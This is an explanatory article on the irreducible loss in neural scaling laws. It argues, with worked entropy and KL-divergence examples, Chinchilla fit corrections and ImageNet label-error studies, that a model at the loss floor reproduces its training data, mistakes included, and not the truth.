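# Irreducible loss in scaling laws: why a model at the floor matches its training data and not the truth

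## What a loss floor measures

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a machine-learning model's error to its size and the amount of data it was trained on. The best-known scaling laws describe large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers use them to decide how large a model to build and how much text to train it on. In these formulas, the error falls smoothly as the model and the data grow, levelling off towards a constant above zero, which researchers call the irreducible loss or the loss floor. The error above this floor is the reducible loss.

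The loss compares a model's predictions with its training examples, whatever those examples contain. A model at the floor is perfect only in the narrow sense that it has matched the source of its examples, including the mistakes, and the reducible loss measures how far a model is from that match. Below, "training target" means the probability distribution from which the training examples come. "Goal" means what the makers want from the model, such as true answers, working code or strong chess moves, which may differ from the training target.

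### Predicting the next token

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. After "The capital of Australia is", it might put 60% on "Canberra", 25% on "Sydney" and the rest on thousands of other tokens. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The same predictions give the probability of a whole passage, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

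Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the text continues with "Canberra", the loss for the model above is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. If it continues with "Sydney", the loss is 1.39. Confident mistakes produce very large losses. The loss is 13.8 for a token that the model gave a probability of one in a million, and infinite for a token that it gave a probability of zero. These losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits, and one bit equals 0.693 nats.

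Part of this loss is unavoidable. Nobody can predict a fair coin better than by giving each side a probability of one half, and that forecast costs 0.693 nats per toss however many tosses one has studied. The lowest cross-entropy loss that any predictor can reach on a distribution p is the entropy of p:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, make the same point with an omniscient predictor, one that has complete knowledge of the process generating the data. Even its loss is above zero if the process itself leaves the next outcome open.

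Now let p be the training target and q the probabilities of a model. Outcomes arrive with the frequencies of p, but the model pays according to q, so its average loss is −Σ p(y) ln q(y). Adding and subtracting the entropy splits this into two parts:

loss = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra loss from predicting p with the probabilities of q. It is never negative. Since ln x is at most x − 1, the sum Σ p(y) ln [q(y)/p(y)] is at most Σ q(y) − Σ p(y), which is at most zero, and the KL divergence is the negative of that sum. It equals zero only when q and p agree everywhere. KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) generally differ, so the order matters below. For text, p and q depend on the preceding context, and both parts of the loss become averages over contexts. Majumdar (2026) states the identity in this form in *Limits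 of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* and notes that it holds exactly for any model.

H(p) does not depend on q, so no change to the model can alter it. Training can only reduce KL(p‖q), which is loosely a distance between the model and its training target. The floor, H(p), is a property of the data and not a distance to anything.

### The scaling law and its constant

The most widely used scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann and colleagues introduced a language model called Chinchilla. From several hundred training runs, with models of up to 16 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

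L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters in the model and D the number of tokens in its training. The other five quantities are fitted constants. The term A/N^α is the extra loss that even a perfectly trained model with N parameters has compared with an ideal predictor. The term B/D^β is the further loss from training on a finite sample for a finite number of steps. As N and D grow without limit, the loss approaches E, which, according to Hoffmann and colleagues, "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". Their fit put E at 1.69 nats per token.

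Majumdar cites corrected estimates of about 0.348 for α and 0.366 for β. With these exponents, using ten times as many parameters shrinks the second term to about 45% of its former size, using ten times as many tokens shrinks the third to about 43%, and neither changes E.

The formula can be read as the identity above, with E as H(p) and the two shrinking terms together as KL(p‖q). Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues had already proposed this reading in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), for a simpler law with one variable that they fitted to images, video and mathematics problems as well as text. For web photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, their models with billions of parameters came within a few nats per image of the fitted constant, which was about 600 nats per image (roughly 3.1 nats for each of 192 tokens). So a nearly perfect model of the data can still have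 a large loss, almost all of it entropy.

This reading has become conventional. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents E as the entropy of natural text, and *Effective Frontiers* (2026) defines the reducible loss as L − E. Theorists disagree more about the shrinking terms than about the constant. In Majumdar's derivation, for instance, the loss above the floor is the larger of the two terms, not their sum, so the scarcer resource sets the limit. The floor is still the same conditional entropy.

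The identity is a theorem, but the claim that a fitted E equals H(p) is an assumption. According to Henighan and colleagues, it requires that the model reproduce the data distribution exactly when given unlimited data, and then unlimited size and computation. If the architecture could not do so, some KL divergence would remain in the constant. Curve fitting can also produce a constant for other reasons. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a scaling law for networks that compress and then reconstruct a language model's internal activity. The researchers expected no floor, because a large enough network of this kind can reconstruct its input perfectly. Yet the formula fitted substantially worse without one, and they did not fully understand why. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the Chinchilla formula becomes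 less accurate as the gap in computation between the fitted runs and the predicted ones widens. A published E is therefore a possibly biased estimate of the entropy. The argument that follows relies only on the identity.

### Seventy per cent right

Suppose that many writers have answered the same question online, 70% with the true answer and 30% with the same common misconception. For simplicity, assume that each answer has only one wording. The training target p then assigns probability 0.7 to the true answer and 0.3 to the misconception.

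A model that copies this 70/30 split has a loss of −ln 0.7 = 0.357 nats when the next writer is right and −ln 0.3 = 1.204 nats when the next writer is wrong. Its average loss is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611 nats, which is the entropy of p, so the model is at the floor. A second model gives the truth a probability of 99%. Its loss is 0.010 nats for the 70% of writers who are right and 4.605 nats for the others, an average of 1.389 nats. The more truthful model therefore has a loss 0.778 nats higher. All of that difference is reducible, and further training on these writers would push the model back towards the 70/30 split.

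| Probability on the true answer | Loss on the writers' answers (nats) | Reducible loss (nats) | Loss if only the true answer counts (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.082 | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0 | 0.357 |
| 90% | 0.765 | 0.154 | 0.105 |
| 99% | 1.389 | 0.778 | 0.010 |

A model that splits its probability evenly carries no information about the question, yet it has a lower loss on the writers' answers than a model that puts 90% on the true answer. The first step down the table, from 50% to 70%, improves both scores, so up to the floor, learning to predict these writers also means learning the answer. Beyond the floor, the score against the truth keeps improving while the score against the writers' answers gets worse.

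In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematics problems with contradictory solutions, half of them correct. When all the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters assigned the correct solution 49% to 51% of the probability, measured against the false alternative, as the decomposition predicts. When the wrong solutions were random, the correct one received about 55% to 57%, somewhat more than its share of the training data.

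That second result is a small departure from the training target, in favour of the truth. By the formula above, leaning to 57% where the data are split evenly adds less than 0.01 nats per answer to the loss. The explanation is unsettled. Krestnikov had suspected that consistent rules survive because they are easier to compress, but two experiments designed to show this turned out to measure something else, and the models did favour the truth over one false rule of a different construction. The models are also small by current standards. The experiment does support the more modest claim that equal exposure to a consistent falsehood and to the truth left these models with no preference between them.

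The distinction between scattered and systematic errors matters in practice because a user can take a model's most probable answer each time instead of drawing answers at random. For the model that copies the 70/30 split, the most probable answer is always the truth, while random draws give the misconception 30% of the time. Matching a flawed source is therefore less harmful where the correct answer is the most common one. This is usually still the case when errors are scattered and differ from source to source, but it may not be when errors are systematic and many sources share them in the same situation. If 40% of writers are right and the other 60% divide equally among six different mistakes, the truth is still four times as common as each mistake. If the 60% all make the same mistake, the most probable answer is wrong.

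### Why the height of the floor is not a measure of error

The height of the floor does not show how reliable the data is. If the shares in the example are swapped, so that 30% of the writers are right and 70% hold the misconception, the entropy is still 0.611 nats. This is because the formula for entropy uses only the probabilities of the answers, not which answer is true.

The floor is more misleading when comparing scattered errors with systematic ones, because the source whose most common answer is false can have the lower floor. If 40% of writers are right and six different mistakes are made by 10% each, the entropy is 1.748 nats. If 40% are right and the other 60% share one mistake, it is only 0.673 nats.

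In the extreme case, a source always makes the same mistake. Its answers are perfectly predictable, so their entropy is zero and a model can reach zero loss by repeating the mistake. The same problem arises for measures built on entropy. Majumdar defines a task's "reliability ceiling" as the fraction of the uncertainty in the output that the input resolves, and describes tasks with a ceiling of one as fully verifiable. This is a sensible measure of how reliable a model could become if the target outputs are correct. But a source that gives one fixed wrong answer to each question would also have a ceiling of one, because the ceiling measures how fully the input determines the target. Whether the target is correct has to be established separately.

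A floor can also be high for harmless reasons. If every writer gives the true answer but chooses freely among eight equally common phrasings, the entropy is ln 8, or 2.08 nats. Similarly, as Majumdar points out, programs with different variable names, formatting or algorithms can all meet the same specification, so the entropy of the text is above zero even when every program works.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ran into both problems when they tried to use entropy to detect wrong answers. They measured the entropy of a model's own answers, but at the floor these have the same distribution as the training target, so both problems apply there too. Entropy over exact wording treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, so it is misleadingly high when one correct answer has many phrasings. They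 therefore sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and computed the entropy over the groups. Averaged over 30 combinations of tasks and models, this raised the score for telling wrong answers from right ones from 0.691 to 0.790, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Grouping removes only the harmless part of the entropy, which comes from differences in wording. They state that the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong because its training data were wrong. No refinement of the entropy could help in that case, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer has zero entropy over meanings.

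### The goal as a second distribution

What the loss on the training data leaves out can be written in the same notation. Let g be the goal distribution, meaning the probabilities that an ideal model would have from the point of view of its makers. In the example, g puts all its probability on the true answer; for a task with several good answers, it would spread its probability over them. The loss of a model q on examples from g splits in the same way as before:

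loss on the goal = H(g) + KL(g‖q)

Suppose the model reaches the floor of its training data, so that q = p. Its loss on the goal is then H(g) + KL(g‖p). The first term is again harmless, since even an ideal model would have this loss. The second is the divergence between what the makers want and what the data contain. Adding parameters (N) or examples from the same source (D) brings q closer to p but does not change p, so it cannot reduce KL(g‖p).

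For the 70/30 writers, H(g) is zero and KL(g‖p) is −ln 0.7, or 0.357 nats. For the source that always errs, KL(g‖p) is infinite, because p gives the truth zero probability. If only 30% of the writers are right, KL(g‖p) is 1.204 nats. A model that starts with an even split has a loss of 0.693 nats on the goal. By the time it matches these writers, its loss on their answers has fallen by 0.082 nats, but its loss on the goal has risen by 0.511. If 70% of the writers are right, the loss on the goal falls by 0.336 nats instead, but the loss on their answers still falls by 0.082, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the training loss alone.

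Both p and g depend on context, however, and context can reveal what kind of source is writing. Suppose that the well-informed writers in the example have a recognisable style. After a passage in that style, the training target puts all its probability on the truth, and KL(g‖p) is zero. After a passage in the style of the misinformed writers, it puts all its probability on the misconception. The entropy falls from 0.611 nats to zero in both cases. Majumdar calls this resolvable uncertainty, meaning that further context can remove it but scaling cannot. So a model at the floor may well contain the correct answer and produce it after a suitable opening, even if a bare question produces the mixture. This weakens the conclusion but doesn't overturn it, because someone still has to supply that opening, and it helps only where part of the source was right and can be told apart from the rest. The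 other remedies change the target itself, through different data or through post-training, which is later training on chosen demonstrations, ratings or rewards.

Henighan and colleagues nearly measured the leftover term. They trained models on YFCC100M, a large set of web photographs, and computed the models' loss on ImageNet. ImageNet was not a goal in the present sense, but the mathematics is identical: in the limit of infinite scale, the loss should approach the entropy of ImageNet plus KL(ImageNet‖YFCC100M). The measured loss did follow a power law plus a constant, and it depended on model size only through the loss on YFCC100M. But the constant combined the entropy and the divergence, and separating them required an independent estimate of ImageNet's entropy, which they could not obtain because their models overfitted that dataset. When a loss curve on goal data flattens, then, its shape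 does not show whether it is approaching harmless variety or a permanent mismatch. Telling them apart takes an independent measurement of the goal, such as a chess engine's evaluation of a move or a second inspection of an image whose label may be wrong.

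## Web text: estimating the floor of language models

Nobody has measured the entropy of web text directly. That would require knowing how often each word follows a given passage, and a passage of more than a few words seldom occurs twice. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that the number of possible passages grows exponentially with their length. Counting is therefore infeasible for all but short passages. Researchers instead train models of many sizes, fit a curve to their losses and estimate the entropy as the level at which the curve would flatten.

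A trained model's loss on fresh text is an upper bound on the entropy, because the KL divergence is never negative. The estimate of how far the entropy lies below that bound comes entirely from the shape of the fitted curve.

Henighan and colleagues, who first interpreted the constant as an entropy, had reason to trust it for images because they got nearly the same value whether they fitted the loss against model size or computation. The fits gave 2.64 nats per token both times for 16×16-pixel images, and 2.20 and 2.21 for 32×32-pixel images. For text, they fitted a pure power law, which has no constant and falls to zero. They wrote that even the largest language models of the time gave no meaningful estimate of the entropy. The first widely used floor for text came two years later, with Chinchilla.

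### The Chinchilla estimate and its correction

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the floor at 1.69 nats per token by fitting the five constants in the Chinchilla formula. A computer adjusted the constants until the predicted losses were close to the observed ones, starting from a grid of initial guesses and keeping the best result.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. They reconstructed 240 of the more than 400 training runs from a published chart, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. The colour scale ran from 2.00 to 5.00 nats, so the floor lay below every loss on the chart. Their own fit put it at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, about four standard errors above the original 1.69. The reconstruction is accurate only to about 0.01 nats per run, but this error is too small to explain the difference. One of the Chinchilla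 paper's lead authors later confirmed that the difference arose because the original code averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, which made the values so small that the search stopped too early.

The same fault had made the error bars implausibly narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval from 0.454 to 0.455 for one exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such precision would have required more than 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes a second extraction of data from the same chart, which gave an interval more than forty times as wide.

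A correction of 0.12 nats is small compared with a floor of 1.8, but large compared with the reducible loss. The Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model, the original constants give a loss of 1.92 nats, of which 0.23 is reducible. The corrected constants give 1.97 nats, of which 0.16 is reducible. The correction therefore lowers the estimated reducible loss by almost a third, even though the model is the same.

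The standard error of 0.03 also covers only the uncertainty from the chance selection of runs. It is calculated as if the formula were right and the search had found the best constants. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. For each set they ran the standard search, then looked for other constants that matched the runs at least as well, and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest training computation. The predicted computation needed to reach a given loss differed between such fits by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this spread comes from poor searching, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the best possible. But on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the optimum still disagreed by a factor of 75. The floor is the predicted loss with unlimited resources, and the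 data seem unlikely to determine it more precisely than the predictions for limited resources.

### Where the estimates stand in 2026

Losses per token are hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently, so recent work often reports the loss per byte. A byte is roughly one character in English. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) studies how much separately trained models disagree and what share of their reducible loss this disagreement reveals, which requires an estimate of the floor. For educational web text, with at most 512 bytes of preceding context, it extrapolates the losses of publicly released models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. The lowest loss any model reached under these conditions was 0.638, by Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base. If the extrapolation is right, only 7% of that model's loss is reducible.

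Their second estimate shows how uncertain such a figure is. It uses web pages collected in August 2026, which the models were less likely to have seen in training, with up to 1,024 tokens of context. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues assumed one shared floor for five families of models, tried many values for it, and refitted the other constants each time. The best value was 0.317 nats per byte (0.458 bits), and values from 0.260 to 0.352 fitted almost as well. But another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, had already reached a loss of 0.334, which ruled out any higher floor, so the researchers had to cap the range there by hand. Within the remaining range, DeepSeek's model could already be at the floor, or up to 22% of its loss could be reducible.

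An earlier extrapolation, which the same paper reuses in one comparison, put the floor for C4, a collection of web text from 2019, at 0.437 nats per byte. Two of the models tested are below it, at 0.430 and 0.417. Memorisation may be part of the reason, along with error in the extrapolation. The models may have been trained on those pages, and a model's loss on a memorised page can be lower than the page's entropy.

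Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call uncertainty about the floor the most important limitation of their results, and one of their main findings depends on its value. As models get larger, the share of the reducible loss that disagreement reveals grows at the three non-zero floors they compared, but shrinks in all four public model families if the floor is zero.

Even a model known to be close to the floor might have much to gain. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image models to classify photographs, the classification loss kept falling as a power law in model size, well past the size where the pixel-prediction loss had begun to level off. They concluded that much of the meaning may lie in the last few bits of loss above the floor.

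### The entropy of text, or the limit of a method

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adopts the strictest form of the usual interpretation, treating the constant as a bound set by the data that no model can attain. There are good reasons to doubt that a fitted constant is always such a bound.

The clearest counterexample comes from data whose entropy is known. Henighan and colleagues also trained models on computer-generated mathematics problems and counted only the loss on the answers. Each answer follows from its question, so the entropy is zero. Yet on test problems harder than those in training, the fitted constant was 0.28 nats per character in one fit and 0.14 in the other. The researchers suspected that a training setting had distorted the second fit. These nonzero constants therefore reflect the models, their training or the mismatch between easy and hard problems.

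The floor also depends on how the data is encoded. Henighan and colleagues found a floor of 6,806 nats per image for photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, and 1,047 for photographs of 64 by 64 pixels that they first compressed into 256 codes each. The compression discards detail, and the floor describes only what is left. Dividing text into tokens normally discards nothing, but it changes the unit. On the August 2026 pages, an average token covered 4.7 bytes for one family of models in the study by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues and 4.9 bytes for another. A floor of 0.317 nats per byte is therefore 1.49 nats per token for the first family and 1.56 for the second. Chinchilla's floor of 1.69 nats per token is likewise specific to one tokenizer and one body of text, and doesn't apply to English in general.

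A different formula can remove the floor altogether. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on computer code, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters, and fitted two formulas to the same losses. The Chinchilla formula gave a floor of 0.219. The other was the Farseer law, in which the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model. Its counterpart to the constant is

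exp(−0.0047 · N^0.239 − 0.8188)

where N is again the number of parameters. This term shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the formula has no floor. It also fitted slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% against 1.03%. In three larger runs that Luo and colleagues had kept out of the fit, the Farseer predictions were off by 0.1% to 1.0%, while those of the Chinchilla formula were too high each time, by 1.7% to 3.5%.

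Luo and colleagues go too far in suggesting that scaling may have no theoretical ceiling for code. The largest of the three test models had 6.4 billion parameters, and runs of this size provide little evidence about the floor, because a formula with a floor of 0.219 and one with no floor differ by only 0.2 percentage points in average error. At 100 billion parameters and with unlimited data, the Farseer term is still about 0.06, while the Chinchilla formula gives 0.22, but none of the runs comes near the scale needed to tell which is right. A floor of exactly zero would also mean that the preceding code determines every variable name and comment.

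#### More context, less entropy

The most fundamental doubt about estimates of the floor concerns context. The next word is easier to predict after a chapter than after a sentence, so the entropy of text depends on how much context is given. Let H_n be the entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it. H_n never increases as n grows, and its limit, H_∞, is the entropy rate of the language.

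A language model makes predictions at every position in its context window, including the first, where it has almost no context. Its loss is the average over these positions. As Cagnetta and colleagues explain, the lowest possible loss at position n is H_n, so the floor for a window of T tokens is the average of H_1 to H_T. This floor depends on the length of the window and is higher than the entropy rate as long as H_n keeps falling.

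How quickly H_n falls is an old question. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, studied the entropy of English around 1950. According to Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Wolfgang Hilberg later reinterpreted Shannon's findings as a power law. In Hilberg's hypothesis, the entropy of a whole passage of t words is

H(t) ≈ h·t + A·t^β

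with h the entropy rate and β between 0 and 1. The second term is the extra uncertainty that arises because a reader of a short passage has not yet picked up its subject, its characters and its habits of phrase. Spread over the passage, it adds A·t^(β−1) per word, which dies away as the passage lengthens. Hilberg put β at 0.5, on slight evidence from passages no longer than 100. Later estimates, which Dębowski cites, used compression programs on collections of up to a billion tokens and found about 0.8 across very different languages. With β at 0.8 the decline is slow. Ten times as much context still leaves 63% of the excess over the entropy rate.

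Cagnetta and colleagues measured the decline with language models, whose losses at each position are upper bounds on H_n. They found that H_n − H_∞ shrinks in proportion to n^−0.325 for a collection of simple machine-written stories and to n^−0.265 for Wikipedia articles. These exponents correspond to a β of about 0.68 and 0.74, between Hilberg's guess and the later estimates. In their theory, this decline also explains why more training data helps. Words far apart are only weakly linked, and a model needs to see enough text to detect the link. With more data, it can use context from further back, so its loss falls as H_n does. The theory predicted the measured rate of improvement with data on both collections without any adjustable constant. If the theory is right, a floor fitted to models with short context windows may be partly due to the length of the window.

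It is unknown whether the decline ever stops. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) describes it as an open question whether the entropy rate of natural language is above zero, and notes that estimates converge extremely slowly. Tanaka-Ishii left the entropy-rate term, h·t, out of her formulas because she could not reliably separate it from the slowly growing remainder in novels of up to about 600,000 characters. Scaling laws have the same problem, because a constant plus a slow decline looks much like a slower decline without a constant, both in the statistics of a text and in the losses of models trained on it.

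A fitted floor is best read as a rough estimate of the entropy of a particular kind of text at a particular context length, plus the loss from anything the models tested could never have learned. If the true floor is lower than the fitted one, models have further to go before they match their training data, but they are still approaching that data rather than the truth.

### What the floor contains

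Web text has several sources of entropy, and they matter very differently to a model's developers. In each invented example below, two continuations are equally common in the training data. A model at the floor assigns each a probability of 50%, so its average loss is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

| Source of the uncertainty | Equally common continuations | Loss at the floor (nats) | Extra loss on the goal (nats) |
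|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of words | a "big" or a "large" house | 0.693 | 0 |
| A fact missing from the context | the writer's sister was born in "May" or in "June" | 0.693 | 0.693, or 0 once the context gives the month |
| A spelling mistake | "separate" or "seperate" | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Writers who contradict each other | one "can" or "cannot" see the Great Wall from the Moon | 0.693 | 0.693 |

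The loss is 0.693 nats in every row. The last column is KL(g‖p), the divergence between the goal and the training target. It is zero in the first row because the makers are happy with either word. In the second row the model needs information, which a user or a search engine could supply. In the last two rows the makers want one continuation, but training on the data moves the model towards an even split.

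A model's errors on facts that the training data settle are not part of the floor. Henighan and colleagues asked models of the GPT-3 family, an early series from OpenAI, for the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest models gave no sensible answer, somewhat larger ones put most of their probability on George Washington for both questions, and only the larger ones got both right. The middle group's error was reducible loss. Uncertainty about the sister's birthday is part of the floor, because a model can't learn the date from any amount of other people's writing.

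For a whole text, the sources add up. Suppose that a writer first decides what to assert, then how to word it, and then makes some slips in typing, and that a careful reader could recover all three from the page. The rules of probability then give

H(text) = H(assertions) + H(wording | assertions) + H(slips | assertions, wording)

where the bar means "given". The first term covers both facts that the context leaves open and disagreements between writers who are right and writers who are wrong. A scaling law is a fit to the total. The training data contain only the finished text, with no marks to show which words the writer chose freely, which were slips and which were false, so any division of the total that adds up to the same sum fits the losses equally well. A more precise value of E would not help.

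The contribution of typing errors can at least be guessed. If one character in a thousand were a random slip, uncertainty about where the slips fall would add 0.011 bits per character, and uncertainty about which of 25 wrong letters appears would add another 0.005. Together this is under 3% of the 0.593 bits per byte that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues extrapolated. The calculation also bears on the conjecture that the entropy rate might be zero. Random slips can't be predicted from any amount of context, so the floor for text as people actually type it must be above zero, though perhaps only slightly.

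False statements are harder to bound, because a misconception adds less to the entropy when nearly every writer shares it. Removing all contradictions from the web by deleting the true statement in each would lower the floor.

### A limit that scale cannot pass

Majumdar argues that no model can exceed a task's reliability ceiling R*, the share of the uncertainty about the desired text Y that the input X removes. The argument relies on the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem which states that processing data can lose information about something else but never add any. A model produces its output from X alone, so that output cannot carry more information about Y than X does, whatever the model's size or design.

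The shortfall from perfect reliability, 1 − R*, then splits into two parts. The resolvable part is uncertainty that further context can remove, such as uncertainty about a company's existing code, a user's preferences or a fact in a database. The subjective part comes from things with no settled value, where the right output depends on the reader, the cultural moment or a judgement of taste that nobody could specify in advance. For example, if a request for a poem leaves six of ten units of uncertainty unresolved, and knowing the user's tastes would settle three of them, the ceiling is 0.4 without that knowledge and 0.7 with it. No model can gain the remaining 0.3, however much context it has.

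As evidence, Majumdar compares the best language models' scores on public tests. On most writing tests, the scores have clustered well below the maximum, while on the mathematics tests where scores have clustered, they are close to it. This fits the argument but does not establish it, since scores might also cluster because developers train their models in similar ways or because graders of writing disagree.

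The theorem is sound, but it limits how well a model can predict one particular text, which is often not what people want. Someone who asks for a poem does not want the exact poem a particular writer would have produced. Majumdar allows for this in code, where the ceiling is 1 if all programs that pass the same tests count as equivalent. Treating poems of equal merit as equivalent would also remove much of the subjective part, because much of it is free choice, as in the first row of the table. Disagreement about which poems are good would remain, but the makers share no single goal on that question that a model could fail to meet.

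## Image classification: labels that are wrong

Image classification is simpler than web text, where nobody can say how much of the floor comes from variation in wording and how much from falsehood. Each picture has a true class, such as "school bus", and a recorded label, which may be wrong but which anyone can check by looking at the picture again. The model is trained to match the distribution of recorded labels for a given picture, but the goal is to predict the true class.

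Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes that has been the standard test of image classifiers since 2012. Its makers searched the web for the name of each class and asked paid workers whether each photograph showed it. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, and another 50,000 usually serve as the test set.

### The floor under random errors

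Suppose that a picture always shows its true class clearly, but that a share η of the recorded labels is wrong, each wrong label being a random pick from the other K − 1 classes. The recorded label is then the true class with probability 1 − η and any particular other class with probability η/(K − 1). The K − 1 wrong classes contribute equal terms to the entropy, so the floor is

H = −(1 − η) ln(1 − η) − η ln(η/(K − 1))

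For ten classes and 20% wrong labels, the irreducible loss is 0.179 + 0.761 = 0.940 nats. With perfect labels it would be zero. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, divide this loss by the logarithm of the number of classes to measure what share of the labels' information the errors destroy. At 20% wrong labels, the share is 41% for ten classes and 27% for 1,000.

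A model at this floor gives the true class a probability of 80%, so its loss on the true classes is −ln 0.8, or 0.223 nats. But a classifier normally outputs only its most probable class, as a language model does at a sampling temperature of zero. The true class stays the most probable as long as 1 − η is greater than η/(K − 1), which rearranges to

η < (K − 1)/K

When labeling errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes, the correct label remains the most common one for each picture as long as fewer than 90% of labels are wrong with ten classes, or fewer than 99.9% with 1,000. If a fifth of the labels are wrong in this way, a model that matches their distribution and picks the most likely label classifies every picture correctly. Its measured accuracy would be only 80% on a test set with the same error rate.

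Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that, given enough data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy at any error rate below this limit (*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*). In an older experiment close to the limit, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples for every clean one and still got over 90% accuracy on handwritten digits (*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*). If the random labels fall evenly on the ten digits, the true digit has 10.9% of the labels and each other digit has 9.9%.

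When labels are wrong at random, a model needs more data to learn. For two classes, *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) equates D noisy examples with D(1 − 2η)² clean ones, where η is the fraction of wrong labels, so 100 examples are equivalent to 36 clean ones if 20% of the labels are wrong and only 4 if 40% are. Peng and Jin kept the number of correctly labeled examples the same and added wrongly labeled ones until they made up half the total. Accuracy fell from 95.3% to 85.4% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and from 64.5% to 45.9% on 100 of the ImageNet classes. On all of ImageNet it rose from 73.8% to 74.8%, which they attribute to the extra training computation that the added examples required.

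### Errors that depend on the picture

These generous limits depend on wrong labels being scattered over many classes. If annotators confuse each class with only one other, the true class remains the most common label only while η is below one half. More generally, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) showed in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* that the limit is s/(s + 1) when the errors for each class are spread evenly over s others.

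Even this limit fails if some pictures are harder to label than others, because the condition has to hold for each picture. When the average error rate is low, there can still be pictures that most annotators get wrong. In every row of the table below, there are ten classes and 20% of the labels are wrong.

| Where the wrong labels fall | Floor (nats) | Accuracy at the floor, judged by the true class |
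|---|---|---|
| On random pictures, spread over the nine other classes | 0.940 | 100% |
| On random pictures, always the same other class | 0.500 | 100% |
| On one picture in five, which every annotator mislabels in the same way | 0 | 80% |

Oyen and colleagues tested this with a small network and artificial data. Placing the wrong labels where they would do the most harm reduced accuracy markedly, even when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong.

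An ImageNet photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost identical to the viper to non-experts. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, confirmed the correction by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. More votes from non-experts might only have reinforced the wrong label. A bigger network doesn't help either if its training labels share such errors. When Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, trained networks of 8 to 89 million parameters on labels from another model, all levelled off at nearly the same score.

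### Counting errors in the test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated how often labels are wrong in ten common datasets of images, text and sound. For each dataset, they used a model to flag examples whose recorded label looked improbable compared with another label. Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged example, or each of a sample in the two largest datasets, and chose the recorded label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers accepted the recorded label.

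About half of the flagged examples were errors. The error rates averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles. The rate was 0.54% for CIFAR-10 and 5.8% for ImageNet. These are minimum figures, because the workers saw only flagged examples. When experts checked a sample of ImageNet photographs that the model had not flagged, they found errors in 16% of them, which suggests a total error rate close to 20% for ImageNet.

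Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 networks that had learned from ImageNet's training labels. Correcting the errors hardly changed the overall ranking, but it nearly reversed the order on the 1,428 photographs for which most workers preferred the model's suggestion. NASNet-Large, the best network by the old labels, gave the old label on 19.6% of these photographs and the corrected one on 66.3%, which put it 29th. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, gave the old label on only 6.5% and the corrected one on 82.4%, and rose from last place to first. These photographs made up 2.9% of the test set. If their share rose to about 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the whole set.

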